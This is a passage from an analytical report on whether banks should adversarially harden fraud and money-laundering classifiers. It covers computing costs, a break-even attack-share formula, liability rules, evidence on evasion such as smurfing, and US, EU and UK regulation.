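A bank usually trains several candidate models with different settings, and each needs a robustness test as well as a training run. Gerlach and colleagues used verification, an exact test of whether any permitted change to a record would alter its classification. For the two robust forests, verification took 10 to 100 times as long as training, and the time grew very steeply with the depth and number of trees. The researchers had to verify candidates on a small sample of the data, and a faster approximate test gave inconsistent results. In a separate experiment, cutting a forest to a tenth of its trees made the search for a suitable attack size from 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

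Attack-based tests need less computing, but testing a model can still take more attack steps than hardening it. The Delft team tested with up to 100 attack steps and kept the worst of 50 sampled sets of reroutings, compared with 30 steps and 20 samples in training. Testing one model three times at each of six attack strengths takes up to 1,800 steps, while hardening it took at most 1,200, half of them on validation data.

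Independent audits can require another full training run. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) plants chosen records in the training data and uses them to examine the finished model. Some versions use a separate reference model to choose the records, and later audits can reuse that model. For a small image network, one adversarial training run took about 82 minutes on a single Nvidia GH200 chip, and choosing the records took at most two and a quarter minutes.

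The bank has to repeat all of this computing whenever it retrains. Melo and colleagues describe retraining as frequent and expensive, and hope that a robust model will need it less often, but their experiments don't test that. If they are right, less frequent retraining would offset some of the extra computing.

### An example in machine hours

The Feedzai data allow a rough estimate for one bank. If frauds are spread evenly over the 20 weeks, there are about 204,000 in the training period and 81,600 in the validation period. Each round of the procedure attacks 5% of the training frauds and all the validation frauds, for a total of 91,800 attacks. Nearly nine-tenths of these are used only to measure progress.

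The study gives no absolute running times, so the remaining figures are assumptions: 20 rounds, 500 scores per attack, one millisecond on one core per score (including updating the features), and a 32-core machine. Time shifts multiply the result by four.

| Attacked in each round | Attacks per round | Machine hours | With time shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of training frauds, 10% of validation frauds | 18,360 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
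| 5% of training frauds, all validation frauds | 91,800 | 8 | 32 |
| All training and validation frauds | 285,600 | 25 | 99 |
| All 17 million training payments, all validation frauds | 17.1 million | 1,483 | 5,931 |

Measuring progress on a tenth of the validation frauds would cut the computation by 80% and still leave a sample of more than 8,000 frauds. Attacking legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones would take two months without time shifts and eight months with them.

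If the bank uses the second row's setup with time shifts, retrains monthly, and tries ten settings each time, it would need about 3,800 machine hours a year, or roughly $7,700 at an assumed $2 an hour. If each new model also took a validation specialist five extra days at $100 an hour, the extra staff time would cost $48,000 a year, about six times as much as the computing. But if each score took ten milliseconds, which is plausible if the program recalculates historical features exactly, computing would cost about $77,000 a year, more than the extra staff time.

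## How institutions weigh the cost against their exposure

Hardening a classifier is worthwhile only if criminals alter enough of their transactions. The minimum share they must alter is called the break-even attack share. If they alter none, the institution loses performance on unaltered data and gains nothing in return. It gets the full robustness gain only if they alter every transaction.

### The break-even attack share

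Let $a$ be the share of criminal transactions that are altered, $C$ the clean cost and $G$ the robustness gain. $C$ and $G$ have to be in the same unit, such as percentage points of recall at a fixed false positive rate. The hardened model does worse by $C$ on the unaltered crimes and better by $G$ on the altered ones, so its net advantage is:

$$aG - (1-a)C$$

This is positive when:

$$a > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

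The formula is exact for measures that average over crimes, such as recall at a fixed false positive rate or partial AUC. It is approximate for PR-AUC and F1, because precision doesn't change linearly with the mix of crimes.

In the Feedzai tests, hardening lowered partial AUC on clean payments by 4% to 7% and prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. With $G$ at 30%, the break-even share is 4/34, or 12%, for a 4% reduction on clean payments and 7/37, or 19%, for a 7% reduction. These are rough figures derived from the results of Melo and colleagues, who don't calculate a break-even share.

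These break-even shares are also minimums, because 30% is probably too high for $G$. The simulated attacker could see the model's exact scores, which few criminals can. Also, if $D$ is the fall in the standard model's score under attack, the hardened model can't recover all of $D$, because it starts from a lower score on clean data and can't do better under attack. So $C+G$ is at most $D$, and the break-even share is at least $C/D$, which is 13% to 23% when $D$ is 30%.

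A bank can use this bound to rule out hardening without attacking the hardened model. It needs to know only how much performance hardening loses on unattacked data and how much an attack degrades its current model ($D$). Under Feedzai's most aggressive attacks, which included switching cards, the standard model did no better than guessing. $D$ was close to 100%, so the bound falls to between 4% and 7%.

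The break-even share of altered frauds also depends on how far the bank hardens its model. In the two-feature example, the best hardened model lost 11 points of recall on clean frauds and gained 8 on altered ones, so it raises overall recall only if criminals alter nearly 60% of frauds. The model with equal weights lost one point and gained four, so it breaks even at about 20%. A bank that expects criminals to alter a quarter of frauds would therefore expect to catch more fraud overall with the equal-weights model, but less with the best hardened one.

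Adversarial training lowered the TabTransformer network's recall on clean Lending Club loans by one or two points at a matched false positive rate, and raised its recall under attack by around 60 points. The network's break-even share is only 2% to 3%, although the attacker in that test had full access to the model.

### Adding money and staff time

Recall treats every error of the same kind as equally important and leaves out computing and staff. To include them, let $L$ be the institution's loss on each missed fraud, $c$ the cost of a false alarm, $\Delta f$ any rise in the false positive rate, and $K$ the extra spending on computing and staff. With $N_1$ frauds and $N_0$ legitimate transactions in the period, hardening pays when:

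$$a > \frac{C+B}{C+G}, \qquad B = \frac{N_0\,c\,\Delta f + K}{N_1 L}$$

$B$ is the extra spending as a share of what fraud would cost if the institution caught none of it.

The earlier firm processes 1,000,000 transactions a month, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its standard model has 58% recall at a 1% false positive rate. If hardening lowers recall on unaltered frauds by 5%, to 55.1%, the firm misses 58 more frauds a month when criminals alter none. An attack lowers the standard model's recall by 30%, to 40.6%. In the best case, the hardened model's recall stays at 55.1% under attack, and the firm catches 290 more frauds a month when criminals alter all of them. The two models then catch the same number of frauds when criminals alter 58/348, or about 17%, of them.

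Now suppose that each missed fraud costs the firm $200 and that hardening takes a validation specialist five extra days a month, which costs $4,000 in total. Computing would cost little for a firm of this size. The $4,000 equals the loss from 20 missed frauds, which raises the break-even share to 78/348, or 22%.

This version keeps the false positive rate at 1%. The firm could instead keep catching 58% of clean frauds by flagging about 1,440 more legitimate payments. At $8 per false alarm, those flags would cost $11,520, almost the same as the $11,600 it would lose on 58 missed frauds. The firm should therefore flag the extra payments only if a false alarm costs less than about $8.

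The result is sensitive to how much of each loss the firm bears itself:

| Firm's loss per missed fraud | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|
| $200 | 22% |
| $100 | 28% |
| $50 | 40% |
| $20 | 74% |
| Below about $14 | Hardening never pays |

In the last row, the extra staff time costs more than the firm could save even if criminals altered every fraud. A firm ten times the size could spread the same $4,000 over ten times as many frauds, and its break-even share at $20 would be 22%.

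### Who pays for missed fraud and false alarms

The cardholder seldom pays for card fraud. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and the EU's second Payment Services Directive generally sets a limit of €50. Card-network rules divide the rest between the merchant and the bank that issued the card. For online payments, the merchant usually bears the loss, but the issuer usually bears it if the cardholder went through an extra authentication step. A missed $200 fraud may therefore cost the issuer $200 or almost nothing. A payment processor may bear none of the loss, so it would recover the cost of hardening its classifier only if merchants or banks paid for better protection.

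The rules differ more for scams where victims send the money themselves. US rules on electronic transfers generally protect customers when somebody else uses their account, but not when a fraudster tricks them into sending money. In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and the receiver's firms each paying half. In the example above, halving the firm's loss to $100 raises its break-even share from 22% to 28%. A firm may therefore lose money on some hardening that would save money for the two firms combined.

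A wrongly declined payment costs the issuer little directly. EU rules cap the fee it earns on a consumer credit-card payment at 0.3%, or 30 cents on €100. The merchant may lose the profit on the whole sale. The customer may also switch to another card, which can cost the issuer far more than the fee. An issuer that counts only the fee will set $c$ too low and flag too many customers.

A bank that misses money laundering risks a penalty for failing to report it if the authorities later find it, but the bank doesn't lose the laundered money. Large penalties usually follow the failure of a whole monitoring programme. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion, and the Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored over about six years. A few points of classifier recall are small next to a gap like that, so these penalties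 don't help a bank much in setting $L$ for one missed transfer.

Penalties also encourage banks to report too much, because a bank can be fined for failing to file a report but is seldom fined for filing a needless one. The authorities bear much of the cost of reading those reports, so a bank may accept extra false positives from a hardened AML model even when the added robustness doesn't justify them for the bank and the authorities combined.

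### How often criminals try to evade detection

The break-even rule is only as useful as the estimate of $a$, and good estimates are scarce. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) tested one form of evasion on real bank data. Banks raise money-laundering alerts for amounts above secret thresholds. A launderer who learned a threshold could split large sums into payments just below it, a practice known as smurfing.

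In the 2023 version of the study, Jensen and colleagues describe the test in detail. They sort transactions by size into bins on a logarithmic scale, then fit a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold. The curve shows how many transactions to expect near the threshold if nobody is avoiding it. Smurfing should produce a surplus just below the threshold and a shortage just above it:

$$\zeta = \sum_{\text{below}} (n_i - \hat n_i) + \sum_{\text{above}} (\hat n_i - n_i)$$

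Here $n_i$ is the actual share of transactions in bin $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the share the curve predicts. The team resampled the data 10,000 times and treated the result as a sign of smurfing only if $\zeta$ was above zero in at least 95% of the samples.

Jensen and colleagues applied the test to 2019 transactions at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They tested two types of transaction, one with about 50,000 records and the other with about 250,000. Neither showed evidence of smurfing, so there was no sign that the thresholds had leaked. They say this raises confidence in the bank's controls but can't prove that the controls work.

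The result doesn't show that evasion at the bank was below break-even. In simulations, the test always detected smurfing when it affected 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it detected smurfing in two of three settings on the larger dataset and in none on the smaller. Those percentages are of all transactions, while the break-even share is of criminal ones. If 0.1% of transactions were laundering, as in one of IBM's simulated datasets, every launderer could be smurfing and the test might still miss it. To detect smurfing by 12% of launderers, it would have to detect smurfing that affected only 0.012% of transactions.

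The curve also fits the real data less well than the simulated data. On the smaller real dataset, $\zeta$ was −1.0% in one setting and −3.2% in the other. In the simulations, smurfing in 0.5% of transactions raised $\zeta$ by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so smurfing on that scale could have left $\zeta$ below zero in the second setting. The test also covers only payments between roughly half the threshold and the threshold, so a launderer who kept every payment to a quarter of the threshold would avoid both the alert and the test.

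Evidence about other kinds of criminals has a similar gap. In the phishing study described earlier, the 100 adversarial pages were about 2% of those that the detector had marked as uncertain, a group that would not have included pages that fooled it completely. The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also describes attacks on ID.me, a service that checks people's faces for US state agencies. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Without the total number of fraudulent applications, we can't calculate what share involved such attempts.

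The January 2023 attack, which doubled a payment firm's loss rate, allows a rough estimate of exposure. If altered payments caused all the extra losses and were of ordinary size, they made up half of the frauds the firm missed that month. Suppose its model normally missed 42% of frauds, as Feedzai's did, and missed every altered one. For every 100 ordinary frauds, it would then have missed 42 ordinary and 42 altered ones, so altered payments would have made up 42 of 142 frauds, or 30%. If the model caught some altered payments, their share was higher. On these assumptions, exposure rose above the 12% to 19% range within a month.

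Attackers face obstacles that most experiments leave out. Feedzai's random search found a successful alteration for about 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the attack budget, but it had 500 tries per fraud, far more than a thief gets from one stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues add that the model may change while a thief is testing many cards, because fraud systems keep adapting to customers' habits. They say nobody has properly established how many cards an attacker would need to become a realistic threat. They warn that an institution that underestimates the threat is open to any new attack, while overestimating it leads to continuing false alarms and missed ordinary fraud.

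Fraudsters' use of AI may raise an institution's exposure, but the number of AI-assisted frauds doesn't measure that exposure. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to send money may have done nothing to fool the classifier. Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI separates deepfakes that defeat identity checks from attacks on a classifier's decision boundary. Software that tries stolen cards and learns which payments pass would belong in the second category, and it would raise $a$ if it made testing cheaper. Hardening a transaction model addresses that kind of software but does little about cloned voices.

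### Estimating exposure with a second model

A card issuer could estimate its own exposure by running a hardened model in the background, where it scores payments but doesn't affect decisions. Let $R_S$ and $R_H$ be the two models' recall on the same confirmed frauds, at the same false positive rate. The difference between them is the clean cost on the unaltered frauds minus the gain on the altered ones, so:

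$$a = \frac{C-(R_S-R_H)}{C+G}$$

In the example firm, $C$ is 2.9 points and $G$ is 14.5. If the standard model's catch rate on real frauds is two points higher than the hardened model's, the formula gives an attack share of 5%. If the rates are equal, it gives the break-even share of 17%.

The estimate takes time. If the models disagree on a tenth of frauds, a sample of 2,000 frauds gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on the difference in recall, which translates to eight points on the attack share. A year of data would reduce the margin on the attack share to between two and three points, but criminals may have changed their methods by then.

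The method also assumes that real alterations resemble the ones used in training, because $G$ comes from simulated attacks. If criminals use a tactic that fools both models equally, the formula will show little or no evasion. The issuer also may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Missing labels are a worse problem for money laundering, because successful evasion usually leaves no label.

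### When criminals respond to the defence

The break-even formula assumes a fixed attack share, but criminals choose their tactics partly in response to the model. Data from before hardening can understate exposure because criminals had no reason to alter payments that were already getting through. Data from after hardening can also understate it, because criminals stop altering payments if hardening makes this pointless. The bank may then conclude from the lack of attacks that it doesn't need the hardened model.

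Let $a_S$ be the attack share if the bank keeps its standard model and $a_H$ the share if it hardens. $D_S$ and $D_H$ are the falls in recall that alteration causes in each model. Hardening then pays when:

$$a_S D_S - a_H D_H > C$$

If the two shares are equal, the condition is the same as the original rule. If hardening deters alteration completely, the condition becomes $a_S > C/D_S$. The bank has to estimate how many criminals would alter their payments if it kept the standard model, which it can't observe once it has hardened the model.

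Prices give some idea of how criminals would respond. If a successful fraud is worth $200 to a thief, and altering it raises the chance of passing the standard model by 17.4 percentage points, as in the example, the alteration is worth $34.80. In Kireev and colleagues' price list, faking the type of device costs $0.10 and using a different type of card costs $20, so either would be worth buying if it had that effect. Neither would be worth buying against a hardened model that the change doesn't fool.

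A bank could also switch unpredictably between the two models. For a $20 change, the thief's average gain falls below the price of the change once the hardened model handles more than 43% of payments. For a $0.10 change, the threshold is 99.7%. Switching could therefore avoid some of the hardened model's performance loss on unaltered payments when evasion is expensive, but against cheap changes the bank would have to use the hardened model almost all the time.

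Deterring criminals from one tactic may only move them to another. A thief who can't gain by changing the device may try a different amount, or a different firm, as the attackers in the January 2023 case appear to have done. If thieves move to another firm, the first firm benefits, but payment users as a whole do not. If they stay but switch to a tactic that hardening doesn't cover, the firm loses accuracy on legitimate transactions and gets little protection in return.

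### Retraining and models held in reserve

An institution can respond to a sudden rise in exposure without hardening its model permanently. It can retrain the standard model when fraudsters change tactics, or keep a hardened model ready and switch to it during an attack.

To compare these options for the example firm, suppose criminals alter half of all frauds during an attack. The standard model then misses 174 more frauds a month than usual. The hardened model misses 58 more a month than the standard model's usual number, whether or not there is an attack. Assume also that a retrained model performs as well as the hardened one but takes a month to prepare, and that the firm can switch to a reserve model after about a week. The table gives the extra frauds missed in a year.

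| Option | Two-month attack | Attack lasting all year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model throughout | 348 | 2,088 |
| Hardened model throughout | 696 | 696 |
| Standard model, retrained after a month | 232 | 812 |
| Standard model, hardened reserve after a week | 145 | 725 |

If an attack lasts two months, the average attack share over the year is about 8%. This is below the break-even share of 17%, and permanent hardening is the worst option. But the share during the attack is 50%, so a temporary switch is worthwhile. If the attack lasts all year, permanent hardening misses the fewest frauds, though the reserve model comes close.

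Keeping a reserve model up to date would cost this firm $4,000 a month, even in quiet months, or $48,000 a year. In the two-month case, the reserve model stops 87 more frauds than retraining does, which saves only $17,400, so retraining is the better choice. A firm ten times as large would save $174,000 for about the same staff time, which is more than the reserve model would cost.

The comparison uses an optimistic timeline for retraining, because a month may not be long enough for the firm to notice the attack, wait for customers to complain, and collect enough examples of the new tactic. The fraudsters may have moved on by then. Zeng and colleagues also describe attacks that exploit repeated retraining to gradually shift a fraud or credit model's decision boundary. Lunghi and colleagues note that retraining can give the most recent data a disproportionate influence, so an attacker may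 need fewer planted transactions. But frequent changes also make the model harder for an outsider to study.

A firm with a reserve model needs a reliable signal for when to switch to it. If the reserve already runs in the background, one possible signal is a rise in confirmed frauds that it flags and the standard model misses. The reserve also has to cover the tactic thieves are using. One trained on changes of device would be no help if thieves began using aged accounts, while retraining would at least be based on the new frauds. A firm can do both, using the reserve to limit losses while it retrains.

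Retraining is a weaker alternative for money laundering, because a bank may never learn that launderers have changed their methods and so never collect the examples it needs. That favours hardening the classifier in advance, but in the Delft experiments hardening brought little benefit when launderers rerouted only a small share of their transfers. A bank that can't observe this share has to judge how launderers are likely to behave when it decides whether to harden.

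### What US regulators and NIST recommend

US bank regulators leave this judgement largely to the banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used for AML compliance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it doesn't oblige any bank to test a fraud classifier against evasion. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

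The guidance recommends that banks test a model before using it, compare its output with real outcomes, and adjust or rebuild it if performance declines. This approach suits retraining better than hardening because it starts from a measured decline. A bank could include evasion in its tests, but it would have to choose the attacks and decide how much loss of recall to accept.

The agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring. A bank that has to replace its model during an attack might rely on that exception. A reserve model could be fully validated in advance, which is an advantage over a model retrained in a hurry.

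Whether the guidance covers an AML system also depends on how the system works. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules without a statistical basis, so the guidance covers a statistical classifier but not a simple alert threshold. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, announced in a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer systems.

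The US Treasury addresses attacks more directly in a framework for managing AI risk in finance, released in February 2026. The framework contains about 230 control objectives, and its themes include cybersecurity and adversarial threats, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*. It creates no new legal obligations, but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A bank may therefore have to explain why it didn't harden a model, even though no rule required it to.

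NIST's taxonomy lists adversarial training as one of three main classes of defence that have held up against evasion attacks. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of a record, and formal verification, which proves that no change within a set limit can alter a result. All three involve a trade-off with accuracy, and NIST describes building accurate models that resist evasion as an open problem. In a presentation, Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, says that organisations can't maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and have to set priorities for each use. Neither source gives a formula for setting those priorities.

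### EU and UK rules

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those used to detect financial fraud, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope. Developers must make high-risk systems suitably accurate, robust and secure, and Article 15 mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Lenders' obligations also cover documentation, traceability and human oversight, according to the trade publication ATM Marketplace.

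These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027. The final text of the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

A lender in the EU will therefore have a legal duty to consider evasion of its credit model, while a bank has no such duty for its payment-fraud model under this part of the Act. The distinction is based on the effect on applicants, who may be refused a loan, much more than on how likely an attack is. The Act doesn't require adversarial training for credit models, so a lender might meet the duty by verifying incomes independently or leaving out fields that applicants can misreport, if that makes the system robust enough.

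Banks have wider duties to keep their fraud systems secure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage and test the risks to their information systems. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover the development, validation and monitoring of models in general terms but don't prescribe adversarial training. The UK's refund rule may give firms a stronger incentive to protect their fraud systems.

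### What institutions have disclosed

Much of the public evidence on industry practice comes from research papers. Melo and colleagues used a payment network's data and features designed for a production system, but they report an experiment, not a deployment. Amazon ran its hardened detector of fake business accounts on live data for a week. The payment firm in the January 2023 case deployed GAMER instead of a hardened model.

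A bank's silence about adversarial training is weak evidence of whether the bank uses it, because banks have good reasons to say little. Criminals could use a public description of the attacks used in training to work out which attacks the bank hadn't considered. In the Spar Nord study, Jensen and colleagues kept even the types of transaction confidential and used invented thresholds in their published simulations. Lunghi and colleagues name confidentiality as a major obstacle to sharing results in fraud research.

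The published studies also omit much of what another bank would need to make the same decision. Melo and colleagues, for example, don't estimate what share of the real frauds in their data had been altered by criminals. Institutions could publish an estimate of this share, with its margin of error, without revealing their models' features or thresholds.
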